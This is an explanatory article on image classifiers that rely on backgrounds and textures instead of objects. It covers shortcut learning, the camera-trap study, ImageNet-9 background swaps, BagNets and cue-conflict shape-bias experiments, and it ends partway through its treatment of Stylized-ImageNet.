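# Image classifiers that rely on background and texture, and why random cropping can fail to correct them

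## What image classifiers learn and what a shortcut is

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cow", "camel" or "teapot". It learns its rule for doing this from examples. Developers collect many pictures, give each one a label, and let an optimisation procedure adjust the program's internal numbers (its weights) until its answers match the labels. The label names one object, but the program receives the whole picture, including the ground, the sky and the light. Anything in the picture that helps predict the label can become part of the rule. Since 2018, much research has examined classifiers that relied more than intended on the grass behind a cow or the pattern of its hide.

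### Training, testing and the usual networks

For each training picture, the classifier produces a probability for every class, and a loss function turns these probabilities into one number that measures the error. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so it is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 2.3 for 0.1. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights by small amounts to lower the average loss over the training set. The loss has no term for where in the picture the evidence lies, so grass that raises the probability of "cow" on cow pictures lowers the loss just as horns do.

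Developers test a classifier on part of the collection held back from training, normally chosen at random, and count how often its first choice matches the label (top-1 accuracy). This detects a classifier that has merely memorised its training pictures. But the held-back pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, so they share its regularities.

Most experiments in this field use ImageNet, a collection from 2009 whose usual version has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. It is the most common benchmark for progress in computer vision, according to *Noise or Signal* (2020), a study of image backgrounds. It became influential in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues showed that a deep neural network could classify its varied images better than the hand-designed methods of the time.

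Their network was convolutional. It slides small grids of weights, often three by three pixels, across the picture and computes the same weighted sum at every position. Later layers do the same with the output of earlier ones, so they respond to larger and larger regions. *Dissecting Image Crops* (2020) notes that introductory courses present this design as a way to make recognition unaffected by shifts and cropping. The vision transformer, a newer design, cuts the picture into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention then combines information from all the patches, with weights that depend on their content.

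The foreground is the pixels of the labelled object, and the background is all the other pixels. Texture is a surface pattern whose statistics stay much the same across a region, such as fur or brickwork. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes global shape, the overall outline and arrangement of an object, from local shape, the form of its small parts, such as an ear or a hoof. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label refers to, so it fails when conditions change. Grass is a clear example when the label is "cow". Hide is a less clear one because it is part of the cow, and it becomes a shortcut only if the classifier identifies cows by that texture alone.

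### Cows, camels and the limits of an ordinary test

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment that has become the field's stock example. Suppose a collection holds 500 photographs of cows, all on grass, and 500 of camels, all on sand (the numbers here are made up). A developer shuffles them, trains a classifier on 800 and tests it on the other 200. The classifier could learn a rule based on the animal, or it could learn to answer "cow" whenever the lower half of the picture is green. Both rules label every training and test picture correctly. They differ only on pictures unlike those in the collection, such as a cow on a beach, which the first rule labels correctly and the second does not.

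In real collections, some photographs break the pattern. If one in ten does, the animal rule scores 100% and the grass rule 90%, so the training data do contain a reason to favour the animal. That reason is weaker than the accuracies suggest, because a classifier that reads only the grass and answers with 90% confidence already lowers the average loss from 0.69 to 0.33. If only one photograph in a hundred breaks the pattern, answering with 99% confidence lowers it to 0.06. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) argues that background colour is a very easy signal to use and that using it "barely hurts the loss".

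Training may leave a classifier relying on a shortcut even when the animal alone would bring the loss to zero. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* with a very small linear model trained with cross-entropy. Each of their 1,000 training examples was a list of 300 numbers. One number always agreed with the label. Another, the shortcut, agreed with the label 90% of the time and was ten times as large. The remaining 298 were random noise. The model classified every training example correctly, but it scored below 40%, worse than random guessing, on test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

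The model relies on the shortcut because doing so takes smaller weights. Many solutions separate the training examples perfectly, and gradient descent on cross-entropy moves towards the one with the smallest weights overall that keeps every example at least a set distance from the decision boundary. Since the shortcut is ten times as large as the reliable number, a weight of 0.1 on it has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the other. The shortcut is wrong on a tenth of the examples, and the model fits those through their noise, which is useless on new data. Puli and colleagues proved that this happens with high probability when the shortcut is strong and large enough and there is enough noise to fit. They also found that neural networks depend on the shortcut.

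For grass in a photograph, the nearest counterpart to being "ten times as large" is probably what *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls availability, meaning how easily a model can extract a cue and use it. In that paper's experiments, networks relied on easily available cues more than the cues' predictive value justified, and deeper networks did so more.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the general account of shortcuts. Of all possible decision rules, some fit the training data, some of those also pass a test from the same source, and only some of those keep working when conditions change. Shortcuts are the rules that fail at the last step. The paper demonstrates this with drawings of stars and moons. In training, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. A small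 network in which every unit connects to every pixel did well on new drawings with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the layout changed, because it had learned positions. A convolutional network could not have made this particular mistake, because its design makes position hard to use. The available shortcuts therefore depend on the network as well as on the data.

Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". People use context too and recognise an object faster where they expect to find it, but they cope much better than networks when the context is missing. In *Shortcuts*, a plain-language essay in The Gradient, three of the same researchers argue that a network can often identify ImageNet objects by background or texture, so a high ImageNet score does not demonstrate object recognition.

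Arjovsky and colleagues attribute part of the problem to shuffling data from different sources together before splitting it into training and test sets. If cows stand on pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% from another, the difference is a sign that pasture is an unreliable cue. Shuffling removes that sign, so a better test keeps the pictures from each country separate.

### The camera-trap study

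Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran a test of this kind in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, which is also the source of the example of cows on beaches. The paper opens with three photographs tagged by a commercial service, ClarifAI. The service tagged a cow on an alpine pasture as "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five tags were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". A third picture, also by the water, got "mammal" but not "cow". Later papers often describe this example incorrectly. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), for instance, credits Beery and colleagues with training a network to tell camels from cows. They did not train such a network, and three photographs can only illustrate the idea.

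One study measured the recognition of wild animals in the American Southwest, using 57,868 images from 20 camera traps, with 15 classes of animal. A camera trap stays in one place and takes a picture when something warm or moving passes, so its background hardly changes from one picture to the next. Each camera had its own mix of species, so the scenery could help a classifier identify the animal. If one camera photographs mostly coyotes, for example, the bush in front of it predicts "coyote".

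Beery and colleagues used nine cameras only for testing and a tenth only for validation. For the other ten, they used images from even days for training and images from odd days for testing. They trained two versions of Inception-v3, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, one on whole frames and the other on boxes cropped around the animal.

| Input | Error at seen cameras | Error at unseen cameras | Difference |
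|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frame | 19.06% | 41.04% | 21.98 points |
| Box around the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.42 points |

On whole frames, the error more than doubled at cameras that were not in the training data. The two test sets had a similar overall mix of species, so species mix probably does not explain the increase. More images from the same places did not help much either. In the box version, quadrupling the images per training camera raised accuracy at unseen cameras by less than three points.

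It is harder to say how much of this gap comes from the background. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, gives the usual explanation that models learn to exploit the scene a fixed camera photographs repeatedly. The box results partly support this. Cutting away most of the scenery roughly halved the gap in percentage points, but the gap did not shrink relative to the error at seen cameras. From seen to new cameras, the error grew by 115% on whole frames and by 140% on boxes. A box still contains some vegetation at its corners, and a new camera also brings different lighting, hardware and viewing angles. The study therefore measures the combined effect of moving to a new place, and the background is one part of that effect.

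The gap has persisted in later work, though its size varies. Fergus cites a study by Schneider and colleagues in which accuracy fell from 95.6% at the training locations to 68.7% at new ones. On the data of Beery and colleagues, the best model compared in *WildIng* (2026) reached 91.70% at seen cameras and 84.47% at unseen ones, so its error nearly doubled. An animal detector had filtered these images first, so the figures are not directly comparable with those from 2018.

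Most systems now first run a detector that finds any animal, then classify only the box cut out around it. According to Fergus, this improved a standard accuracy score by around 25% in one large comparison. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes a system of this type for sub-Saharan Africa. Its accuracy stayed between 89% and 91% in desert, savanna and woodland, which the paper takes as a sign that the model does not rely on any one habitat's background. That reading seems fair, though the detector removes most of the background before the classifier starts.

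How much classifiers rely on background also varies widely between datasets. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) tested classifiers for farm and plant images on patches that showed mostly background. Accuracy fell only from 93.4% to 70.2% on OpenSprayer, but it fell to about chance on PlantDoc and Oxford-102.

### Random cropping and the hope behind it

Detecting the object first requires a detector, and most classes in a collection like ImageNet have none as dependable as those for wild animals. Data augmentation, which was already in use, seemed to offer a simpler remedy. It randomly alters the training pictures each time the network processes them, for example by mirroring them, shifting their colours or adding noise, but keeps their labels. Random cropping is a form of augmentation that cuts a rectangle from a random position in the picture and rescales it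 to the fixed size that the network takes. In its most common form, the rectangle's size is random too. The piece keeps the label of the whole picture, even if it contains little of the object.

Over many rounds of training, random cropping can turn one photograph of a cow into a head against the sky, a flank that fills the frame, and a small whole animal near the edge. The surroundings change while the label stays the same, so the hope is that the network will learn to depend on the cow. Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2017), in *Random Erasing Data Augmentation*, state as a known property of random cropping that it "reduces the contribution of the background in the CNN decision". Their classification experiments compared error rates and did not measure the use of backgrounds, and the crops shifted small pictures by four pixels at most. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised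 Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) still listed a version of the idea, for networks that learn without labels, as a hypothesis for future work.

The reasoning has a gap, because the grass also appears at many positions and scales under the same label. The camera-trap study also gives some reason for doubt. Beery and colleagues trained with random crops that kept at least 65% of the region, and the error at new cameras still more than doubled. They did not train a version without cropping, so their results cannot show whether the crops helped a little or not at all.

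## ImageNet-9: swapping the backgrounds of photographs

The camera-trap study could not separate the effect of the background from the other effects of a new location. Pasting an object from one photograph onto the background of another comes closer to isolating the background's effect, because the object's pixels stay the same. Kai Xiao, Logan Engstrom and colleagues at MIT did this with thousands of ImageNet photographs for *Noise or Signal*. The resulting collection, ImageNet-9, is still a standard test of how much classifiers rely on backgrounds. They tested models from 2020 or earlier, and some recent models score considerably higher.

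### Nine classes and eight versions

ImageNet's classes are narrow, and 116 of them are kinds of dog. Xiao and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, to merge 370 of the classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They needed broad classes because their method depends on bounding boxes (rectangles that mark where the object is), and too few ImageNet photographs have one. The dataset has 5,045 training and 450 test images per class, and random guessing scores 11%.

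*Noise or Signal: The Role of Image Backgrounds in Object Recognition* used GrabCut, an algorithm that finds an object's outline, to cut out the objects. GrabCut makes mistakes, so the researchers checked the test images by hand and removed those where the cut-out missed the object or kept much of the old background.

Removing an object leaves a hole. ImageNet-9 fills it by repeating the largest strip of the picture outside the object's bounding box. It avoids neural networks that fill holes automatically, because such a network may have learned to fill a gap in a picture of a flower with an insect. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), which describes a newer benchmark with 1,137 emptied scenes, does use such a network, but a person supervises the results.

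The test set comes in eight versions:

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Covered with strips of background | Unchanged |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From a random image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a random class |
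| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From the next class in a fixed order |

In the two Only-BG versions, a classifier can use only the background to identify the object. No-FG keeps the background and the object's outline, while Only-FG keeps only the object. The three Mixed versions always include the object and differ only in how the background relates to the label. The background matches the label in Mixed-Same, carries no information about it in Mixed-Rand, and is consistently misleading in Mixed-Next. For example, if "bird" follows "dog" in the class order, every dog in Mixed-Next appears on a background from a bird photograph.

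The separation of object from background is not perfect. A model trained only on objects against black scored about 23% on the background-only versions, twice the chance level, apparently because the size of the hole left by the object gives a clue to what the object was.

### The background gap

The background gap is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. After training on ImageNet, ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, scored 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 6.0 points.

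Comparing Mixed-Rand with Mixed-Same, rather than with the original photographs, isolates the effect of changing the background's class, because images in both sets were made by cutting and pasting. That process leaves rough edges and sometimes traces of the old background, which can lower accuracy whatever the new background is. ResNet-50 scored 96.2% on the original photographs and 19.9 points lower on Mixed-Rand. Its accuracy was already 13.9 points lower on Mixed-Same, where the background still fits the class, so changing the background's class accounts for the remaining 6.0 points.

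The 13.9 points are probably not all due to pasting, though. The classes are so broad that a background from the same class can still be a poor match, such as ice from a penguin photograph behind a parrot. If a model relies on the particular surroundings of parrots, part of that reliance is counted as an effect of pasting, so the gap understates how much the model relies on background.

Xiao and colleagues reported these results for ten models. They trained the lower five themselves on IN-9L, a larger dataset containing all ImageNet images of the nine classes, including those without a bounding box.

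| Model | Trained on | Only-BG-T | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3 | ImageNet | 15.7% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | ImageNet | 11.9% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 17.8% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| Wide ResNet-50x2 | ImageNet | 20.7% | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 |
| DPN-92 | ImageNet | 20.6% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 |
| AlexNet | IN-9L | 41.5% | 76.2% | 54.2% | 22.0 |
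| ShuffleNet | IN-9L | 43.6% | 86.7% | 69.4% | 17.3 |
| ResNet-50 | IN-9L | 43.6% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |
| Wide ResNet-50x2 | IN-9L | 45.1% | 90.6% | 78.0% | 12.6 |
| VGG16-BN | IN-9L | 45.7% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 13.0 |

The gaps run from 6 to 14 points for the ImageNet-trained models and from 13 to 22 for the models trained on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues trained their own models with random resized crops, the most common form of random cropping, but these models still relied on backgrounds. They trained no comparison models without crops, so the gaps don't show whether cropping reduced that reliance.

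In the table, ResNet-50 has a gap of 6.0 points after training on ImageNet and 14.3 after training on IN-9L. One possible reason is that ImageNet's narrow classes force a network to rely on the object, since a forest background does not help distinguish one kind of woodpecker from another. To test this, Xiao and colleagues trained networks on the same photographs, with the number of classes ranging from nine to 144. With 144 classes the gap was 13.3 points, only 2.3 points smaller than with nine.

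The other possible explanation was the amount of training data. Varying the number of training images from a quarter to four times that of ImageNet-9 hardly changed the gap. In a separate table in the paper, however, the gap was 20.2 points for a ResNet-50 trained on Original and 14.3 for one trained on IN-9L, which is about four times as large. More data may therefore help somewhat, but neither explanation accounts for a gap as small as 6.0, and Xiao and colleagues left the question open.

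### What backgrounds contribute

Xiao and colleagues measured how much a background reveals about the object in front of it by training models on the three versions without objects and testing them on ordinary photographs. The models scored between 42% and 49%, about four times chance. On test images altered in the same way as their training images, they scored from 50% to 71%. The model trained on No-FG scored highest, probably because the silhouette preserves the object's outline.

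This shows that backgrounds are informative, but a classifier trained on whole photographs may not use them. To find out whether it does, Xiao and colleagues took a model trained on Original and compared its answers on different versions of each test image. They used Mixed-Rand to measure what the model could do with the object alone, and Only-BG-T to measure what it could do with the background alone. On about 35% of the test images, the model was right on the whole photograph but wrong once the object stood on a random background. They describe these images as requiring their background. The background was harmful on only about 3% of images, where the model was wrong on the whole photograph but right once the object stood on a random background.

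The 35% is best read as an upper estimate, because this comparison does not control for the effects of pasting an object onto a new background. The same model's accuracy fell 12 points, from 86.0% on Original to 73.8% on Mixed-Same, even though the new backgrounds in Mixed-Same come from the right class. Some of the images that "require" their background may have been misclassified only because the object was cut out badly. The share also depends on the model. For the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, the published accuracies imply only that it is at least 20%.

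### Backgrounds that overrule the object

Tests with random backgrounds measure a classifier's average behaviour. Xiao and colleagues also looked for the worst case by trying many backgrounds behind each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier predict the background's class. For example, it might label a fish as an insect when the fish appears in front of certain leaves.

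The most effective insect background made a ResNet-50 classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. For 67% of the non-insect objects, at least one insect background caused this error. Most insect backgrounds caused it far less often than the most effective one.

A figure like 87.5% is less alarming than it sounds because it grows with the number of backgrounds tried. Suppose, for illustration, that each background independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of misleading the classifier about a given object. With 2,000 backgrounds, at least one would still mislead it for about 86% of objects. The search therefore shows how easily someone who chooses the background could mislead the classifier. The background gap is the better guide to how often a misleading background turns up by chance.

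### Training on randomized backgrounds

If backgrounds predict labels in the training data, an obvious remedy is to break the connection. Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the Mixed-Rand version of the training set, where the background says nothing about the label. They compared it with a ResNet-50 trained on Original. (Later researchers have tried many other remedies, often on Waterbirds, a set of birds pasted onto land and water scenes.)

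The new model was 17.3 points more accurate on Mixed-Rand (the paper's full table of results implies 18.0) and 22.3 points more accurate on Mixed-Next. It scored only about 15% on backgrounds alone, and its background gap was practically zero. But accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 86.0% to 73.2%.

That loss of 12.7 points looks like the price of ignoring the background, but the same table suggests otherwise. It also lists a model trained on Mixed-Same, whose training images had the same pasting defects but backgrounds that fitted the label:

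| Training images | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 48.8% |
| Mixed-Same | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% | 45.4% |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 71.1% |
| IN-9L (about four times as many) | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 71.2% |

The model trained on Mixed-Same lost 10.9 points of accuracy on ordinary photographs, even though the backgrounds in its training images still matched the object's class. Training on random backgrounds instead lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by another 1.8 points and raised it on Mixed-Rand by 20.2. Most of the loss on ordinary photographs therefore seems to come from training on crudely pasted pictures, and cleaner cut-outs might avoid much of it.

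The last row shows that training on four times as many ordinary photographs raised accuracy on mismatched images at least as much as randomizing the backgrounds did, and raised it on ordinary photographs too. Although the two models had similar scores on mismatched images, the one trained on more photographs still had a gap of 14.3 points, so it gained a lot from a fitting background. The model trained on random backgrounds did about equally well with fitting and mismatched backgrounds.

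Training on swapped backgrounds makes a model rely less on background only if the new backgrounds are random. Xiao and colleagues also trained a model on Mixed-Next, where the background always came from the next class. It scored 78.1% on test images of the same kind but only 48.5% on Mixed-Same. On the strip-filled backgrounds alone it scored 8.2%, which is below chance. The model had evidently learned that a background from one class indicates an object from the class before it, a shortcut that failed when the pairing changed.

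### Why better models use backgrounds more and resist them better

Xiao and colleagues also compared ImageNet models of different accuracy. The more accurate models tended to score higher on every altered version, including those with only a background, but to have smaller background gaps. MobileNet-v3, the least accurate of the ImageNet-trained models in the first table, scored 15.7% on the strip-filled backgrounds and had a background gap of 13.6 points. DPN-92, the most accurate, scored 20.6% and had a gap of 7.8 points.

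These findings are compatible because background-only images test how much a model can get from the surroundings alone, while mismatched images test which cue prevails when object and background disagree. For example, two models might add up evidence from both cues, with the older one giving the object a weight of 1 and the background 2, and the newer one giving them 5 and 3 (these numbers are again invented). The newer model gets more from the background, so it does better on an empty meadow. But when a dog stands in front of a bird's background, the older model predicts a bird and the newer one predicts a dog, because only the newer one gives the object more weight than the background.

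The measured accuracies are consistent with this, since they rose faster on the three Mixed versions than on backgrounds alone. But the trend has exceptions. EfficientNet-b0 is much more accurate on ImageNet than MobileNet-v3 but did worse on backgrounds alone, and Wide ResNet-50x2 is slightly more accurate than ResNet-50 but has a larger gap.

Xiao and colleagues gave two possible reasons why models keep getting better at using backgrounds. The models may need background information to reach their reported accuracy, or something in their architecture or training method may favour background features. In the second case, developers may have to explicitly discourage the use of those features.

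### Recent scores and harder pairings

Current models do much better on mismatched images, but their gaps have not always shrunk. In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) report scores for DINOv2, a family of vision transformers that learn from images without labels. The base-size model scored 93.1% on Mixed-Same and 87.1% on Mixed-Rand. Its 6.0-point gap equals that of the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in 2020, although its Mixed-Rand score is 10.8 points higher. A larger DINOv2 model had a gap of 5.3 points. Networks trained only on ImageNet with modern methods had smaller gaps than DINOv2, so Aniraj and colleagues concluded that advanced pre-training does not by itself make models more robust to backgrounds.

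Their own system, iFAM, works in two stages. The first uses the whole picture to select the patches that seem to belong to the object, and the second classifies the picture from those patches alone. The background can therefore influence the second stage only through the selection. iFAM scored 93.5% on Mixed-Same and 91.1% on Mixed-Rand, and this gap of 2.4 points was the smallest in their comparison.

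Some recent comparisons leave out the control for pasting, which can change the ranking. In *LeVLJEPA*, Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026) tested three networks trained on images and captions, each with a simple classifier trained on Original. Their own method had the smallest drop in accuracy from Original to Mixed-Rand, at 17.2 points against 18.1 for the next best, SigLIP. On the background gap, which controls for pasting, SigLIP is slightly ahead, with 11.1 points against 11.3. Both differences are small, so the safer conclusion is that the two are about equally sensitive to backgrounds.

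The gap counts only changes between right and wrong answers, so it misses cases where a new background lowers a model's confidence without changing whether its answer is right. *DECAF* (You, 2026), a study of 72 models on ImageNet-9, applied a broader criterion to each image. It counted a model as relying on the background if the model classified the image correctly with a background from the same class, but switching to one from a random class either changed its answer or lowered the probability of the correct class by at least 0.20.

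The worst-case search of 2020 picks a new background for every object and every model, so its results cannot rank models on a common test. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, looked for one difficult arrangement that would work across models and photographs. He took eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background from COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs, and gave each kind of object its own kind of background. He then split 40 ImageNet classifiers into two halves, using one half to find the hardest of the 40,320 possible arrangements and the other to test it on new photographs.

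Li dealt with pasting defects more directly than ImageNet-9 does. He pasted each object back onto its own surroundings and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than eight out of 800. The 14 remaining classifiers averaged 50.3% accuracy over random arrangements and 43.7% on the hardest arrangement. A background combination that is hard for some classifiers is therefore often hard for others, which suggests they have learned similar associations.

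Two combinations, aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea, caused most of the drop. Without those objects and backgrounds, the remaining drop was too uncertain to meet Li's criterion. In the half used to choose the arrangement, accuracy on aeroplanes was 51 points lower against buildings than against plain grey, while no background lowered accuracy on dogs by more than about two points. An average over classes, such as the background gap, hides these large differences between classes.

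## Cue-conflict images: a cat's shape with an elephant's skin

A classifier that ignored every background could still rely on a shortcut, because an object's surface often predicts its label too. Until about 2018, the usual explanation of convolutional networks was that early layers detect edges, middle layers assemble the edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and late layers assemble the parts into a car, with surfaces playing a minor role. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) named this the shape hypothesis in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* and tested it against a texture hypothesis, using pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface of another.

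The evidence for the shape hypothesis was mixed. Visualisations of what a network responds to often highlighted parts of objects, and a study by Ritter and colleagues found that networks gave more weight to shape than to colour. But networks did poorly on sketches, which keep an object's shape and not its texture, and they could still classify photographs after an algorithm had scrambled the overall shape.

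### Networks that see only small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, measured how well a network can classify images without access to global shape. They altered ResNet-50 so that each final feature depends on only a small square of the picture. To do this, they replaced most of the three-by-three convolutions with one-by-one convolutions, which only combine the numbers at a single position. They called the altered network a BagNet and built versions with squares 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide, for pictures 224 pixels wide. The largest square covers about 2% of the picture and the smallest less than 0.2%.

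A BagNet turns each image patch into 2,048 numbers, and a linear classifier converts them into a score for every class. The network averages the scores over all patches and picks the class with the highest average. The average is the same however the patches are arranged, so the network has no information about how they fit together. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

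Top-5 accuracy, the usual measure in this work, is the share of test images whose correct class is among the model's five highest-scoring ones. BagNets reached 87.6% with 33-pixel patches and 80.5% with 17-pixel patches, the latter about the level of AlexNet, Krizhevsky's 2012 network. Geirhos and colleagues report 70.0% with 9-pixel patches and 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Before deep learning, the best methods of this kind counted hand-designed local features and reached about 75%.

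These scores show that a model can do well on ImageNet without global shape, but they don't show that it relies on texture instead, because a small patch can also contain a local shape. The BagNets recognised flamingos by their beaks and book jackets by their lettering, and they used animals' eyes and legs. For the tench, a large fish, the strongest evidence was often fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. The fingers are a shortcut in the strict sense because they are not part of the fish.

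The evidence that ordinary networks work similarly to BagNets was strongest for VGG-16, an older design. Brendel and Bethge rearranged photographs with a texture-synthesis algorithm, which keeps local patterns and destroys the layout. VGG-16 scored 90.1% on the originals and 79.4% on the scrambled versions, which people found very hard to recognize. Brendel and Bethge also blanked out several patches, first one at a time and then together. For VGG-16, when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart, the combined effect was close to the sum of the separate effects, as it would be for a BagNet. Deeper networks such as ResNet-152 combined distant parts of the picture more, so they resemble BagNets less.

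### The cue-conflict experiment

A network that can classify images by texture alone might still rely more on shape. Geirhos and colleagues first tested for this with silhouettes and edge drawings, on which the networks did much worse than people. That result is hard to interpret, because the networks had trained only on photographs and tend to fail on any unfamiliar kind of picture. A better test would use fairly natural-looking pictures whose shape and texture indicate different classes.

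The researchers chose 16 everyday categories, including cat, elephant, bottle, clock and truck. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten per category, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For animals, the texture was usually a close-up of skin or fur. A bottle has no comparable surface, so its texture was a picture of many bottles side by side. They kept only source pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly, so if a network later failed to choose "cat", the reason could not be that the original cat photograph was unrecognisable.

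Geirhos and colleagues combined object photographs with texture pictures using style transfer. The algorithm adjusts the pixels of a new image until a trained network's responses to it resemble those to the object photograph, which preserves the layout, and the correlations between the responses resemble those for the texture picture. The correlations are averaged over the whole image, so they describe a surface pattern but not where anything is. The researchers made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in total. They excluded from the analysis the 80 images whose shape and texture categories matched, because these contain no conflict.

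Ten people classified the images in a dark booth. In each trial, they looked at a small square for 300 milliseconds, then saw the image for 200 or 300 milliseconds (the paper gives both figures). A noise pattern then filled the screen for 200 milliseconds to limit further processing in the brain and make the comparison fairer to networks that process an image in a single pass. Participants had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They were told to choose the object they saw, with no mention of shape or texture.

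The networks had learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the researchers used the WordNet hierarchy to map these to the 16 categories. "Tabby cat", for instance, counted as "cat". The paper's best-known image has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 assigned 71.1% to "tabby cat" for the original photograph, but for the combined image it assigned 63.9% to "Indian elephant", and no kind of cat was among its top three classes.

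Shape bias summarises the answers to all the images in one number:

shape bias = S / (S + T)

Shape bias is S / (S + T), where S is the number of images for which the network's answer matches the shape category and T is the number for which it matches the texture category. The formula leaves out answers that match neither. Suppose a network chooses the shape category for 150 of the 1,200 images, the texture category for 450 and neither for the other 600. Its shape bias is 150 / (150 + 450), or 25%, although only 12.5% of all its answers matched the shape.

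| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they almost always matched the shape, whereas all four networks gave the texture answer more often than the shape answer. Several follow-up tests supported this difference. A second group of people still gave many shape answers when told to ignore shape and report the texture. Deeper networks, more compact networks and a network trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs, also gave more texture answers than shape answers.

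In a control experiment, the researchers filled silhouettes with texture instead of using style transfer, and the networks' preference for texture was weaker. The size of the preference therefore depends partly on how the images are made. Burgert and colleagues, among others, have since criticised both the images and the measure, and the next section takes up their objections.

### Training on photographs in the style of paintings

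Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the preference came from the training data. In ImageNet, elephant skin nearly always belongs to an elephant, so a network that has learned the skin gains little by learning the outline as well. If so, the same network should learn to use shape once texture stops predicting the label. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, later supported the premise that the architecture is not to blame. They trained networks on images with conflicting cues and found that the networks learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. (Random cropping may also contribute to the preference, as a later section discusses.)

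Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet to remove the link between texture and label. They gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. They used AdaIN, a fast style-transfer method that shifts and rescales a photograph's features inside a network until their average and spread match those of the painting, then turns the features back into a picture. A lemur might come out in thick brushstrokes or flat blocks of colour, with its outline mostly intact but a surface that no longer helps to identify it. They made the cue-conflict images with a different style-transfer method, so a network could not do well on them merely by getting used to the quirks of AdaIN.

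Geirhos and colleagues used BagNets to check that classifying Stylized-ImageNet required more than local patterns. A BagNet limited to 9-pixel patches reached a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% when trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet. With 33-pixel patches, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 48.9%. (These ImageNet scores are slightly lower than the ones Brendel and Bethge measured for BagNets.) Accuracy fell much less for an unrestricted ResNet-50, from 92.9% to 79.0%.

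Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised the shape bias of ResNet-50 from 22% to 81%. The network also transferred well to ordinary photographs, with a top-5 accuracy of 82.6%, whereas a network trained on ordinary photographs reached 16.4% on stylized ones. This contrast is less striking than it looks, because the stylized training started from weights already trained on the ordinary photographs in ImageNet.

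In top-1 accuracy, the price of training on stylized images alone was about 16 points. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also trained on both collections together, and then trained the resulting network further on ordinary ImageNet, a step known as fine-tuning:

| ResNet-50 trained on | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | Object detection score | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
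| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The detection score measures how well a system built on the network draws boxes around objects in Pascal VOC, another image collection, and higher is better. Corruption error measures mistakes on ImageNet-C, a copy of the ImageNet test images with 15 kinds of damage such as noise, blur and fog, and lower is better.

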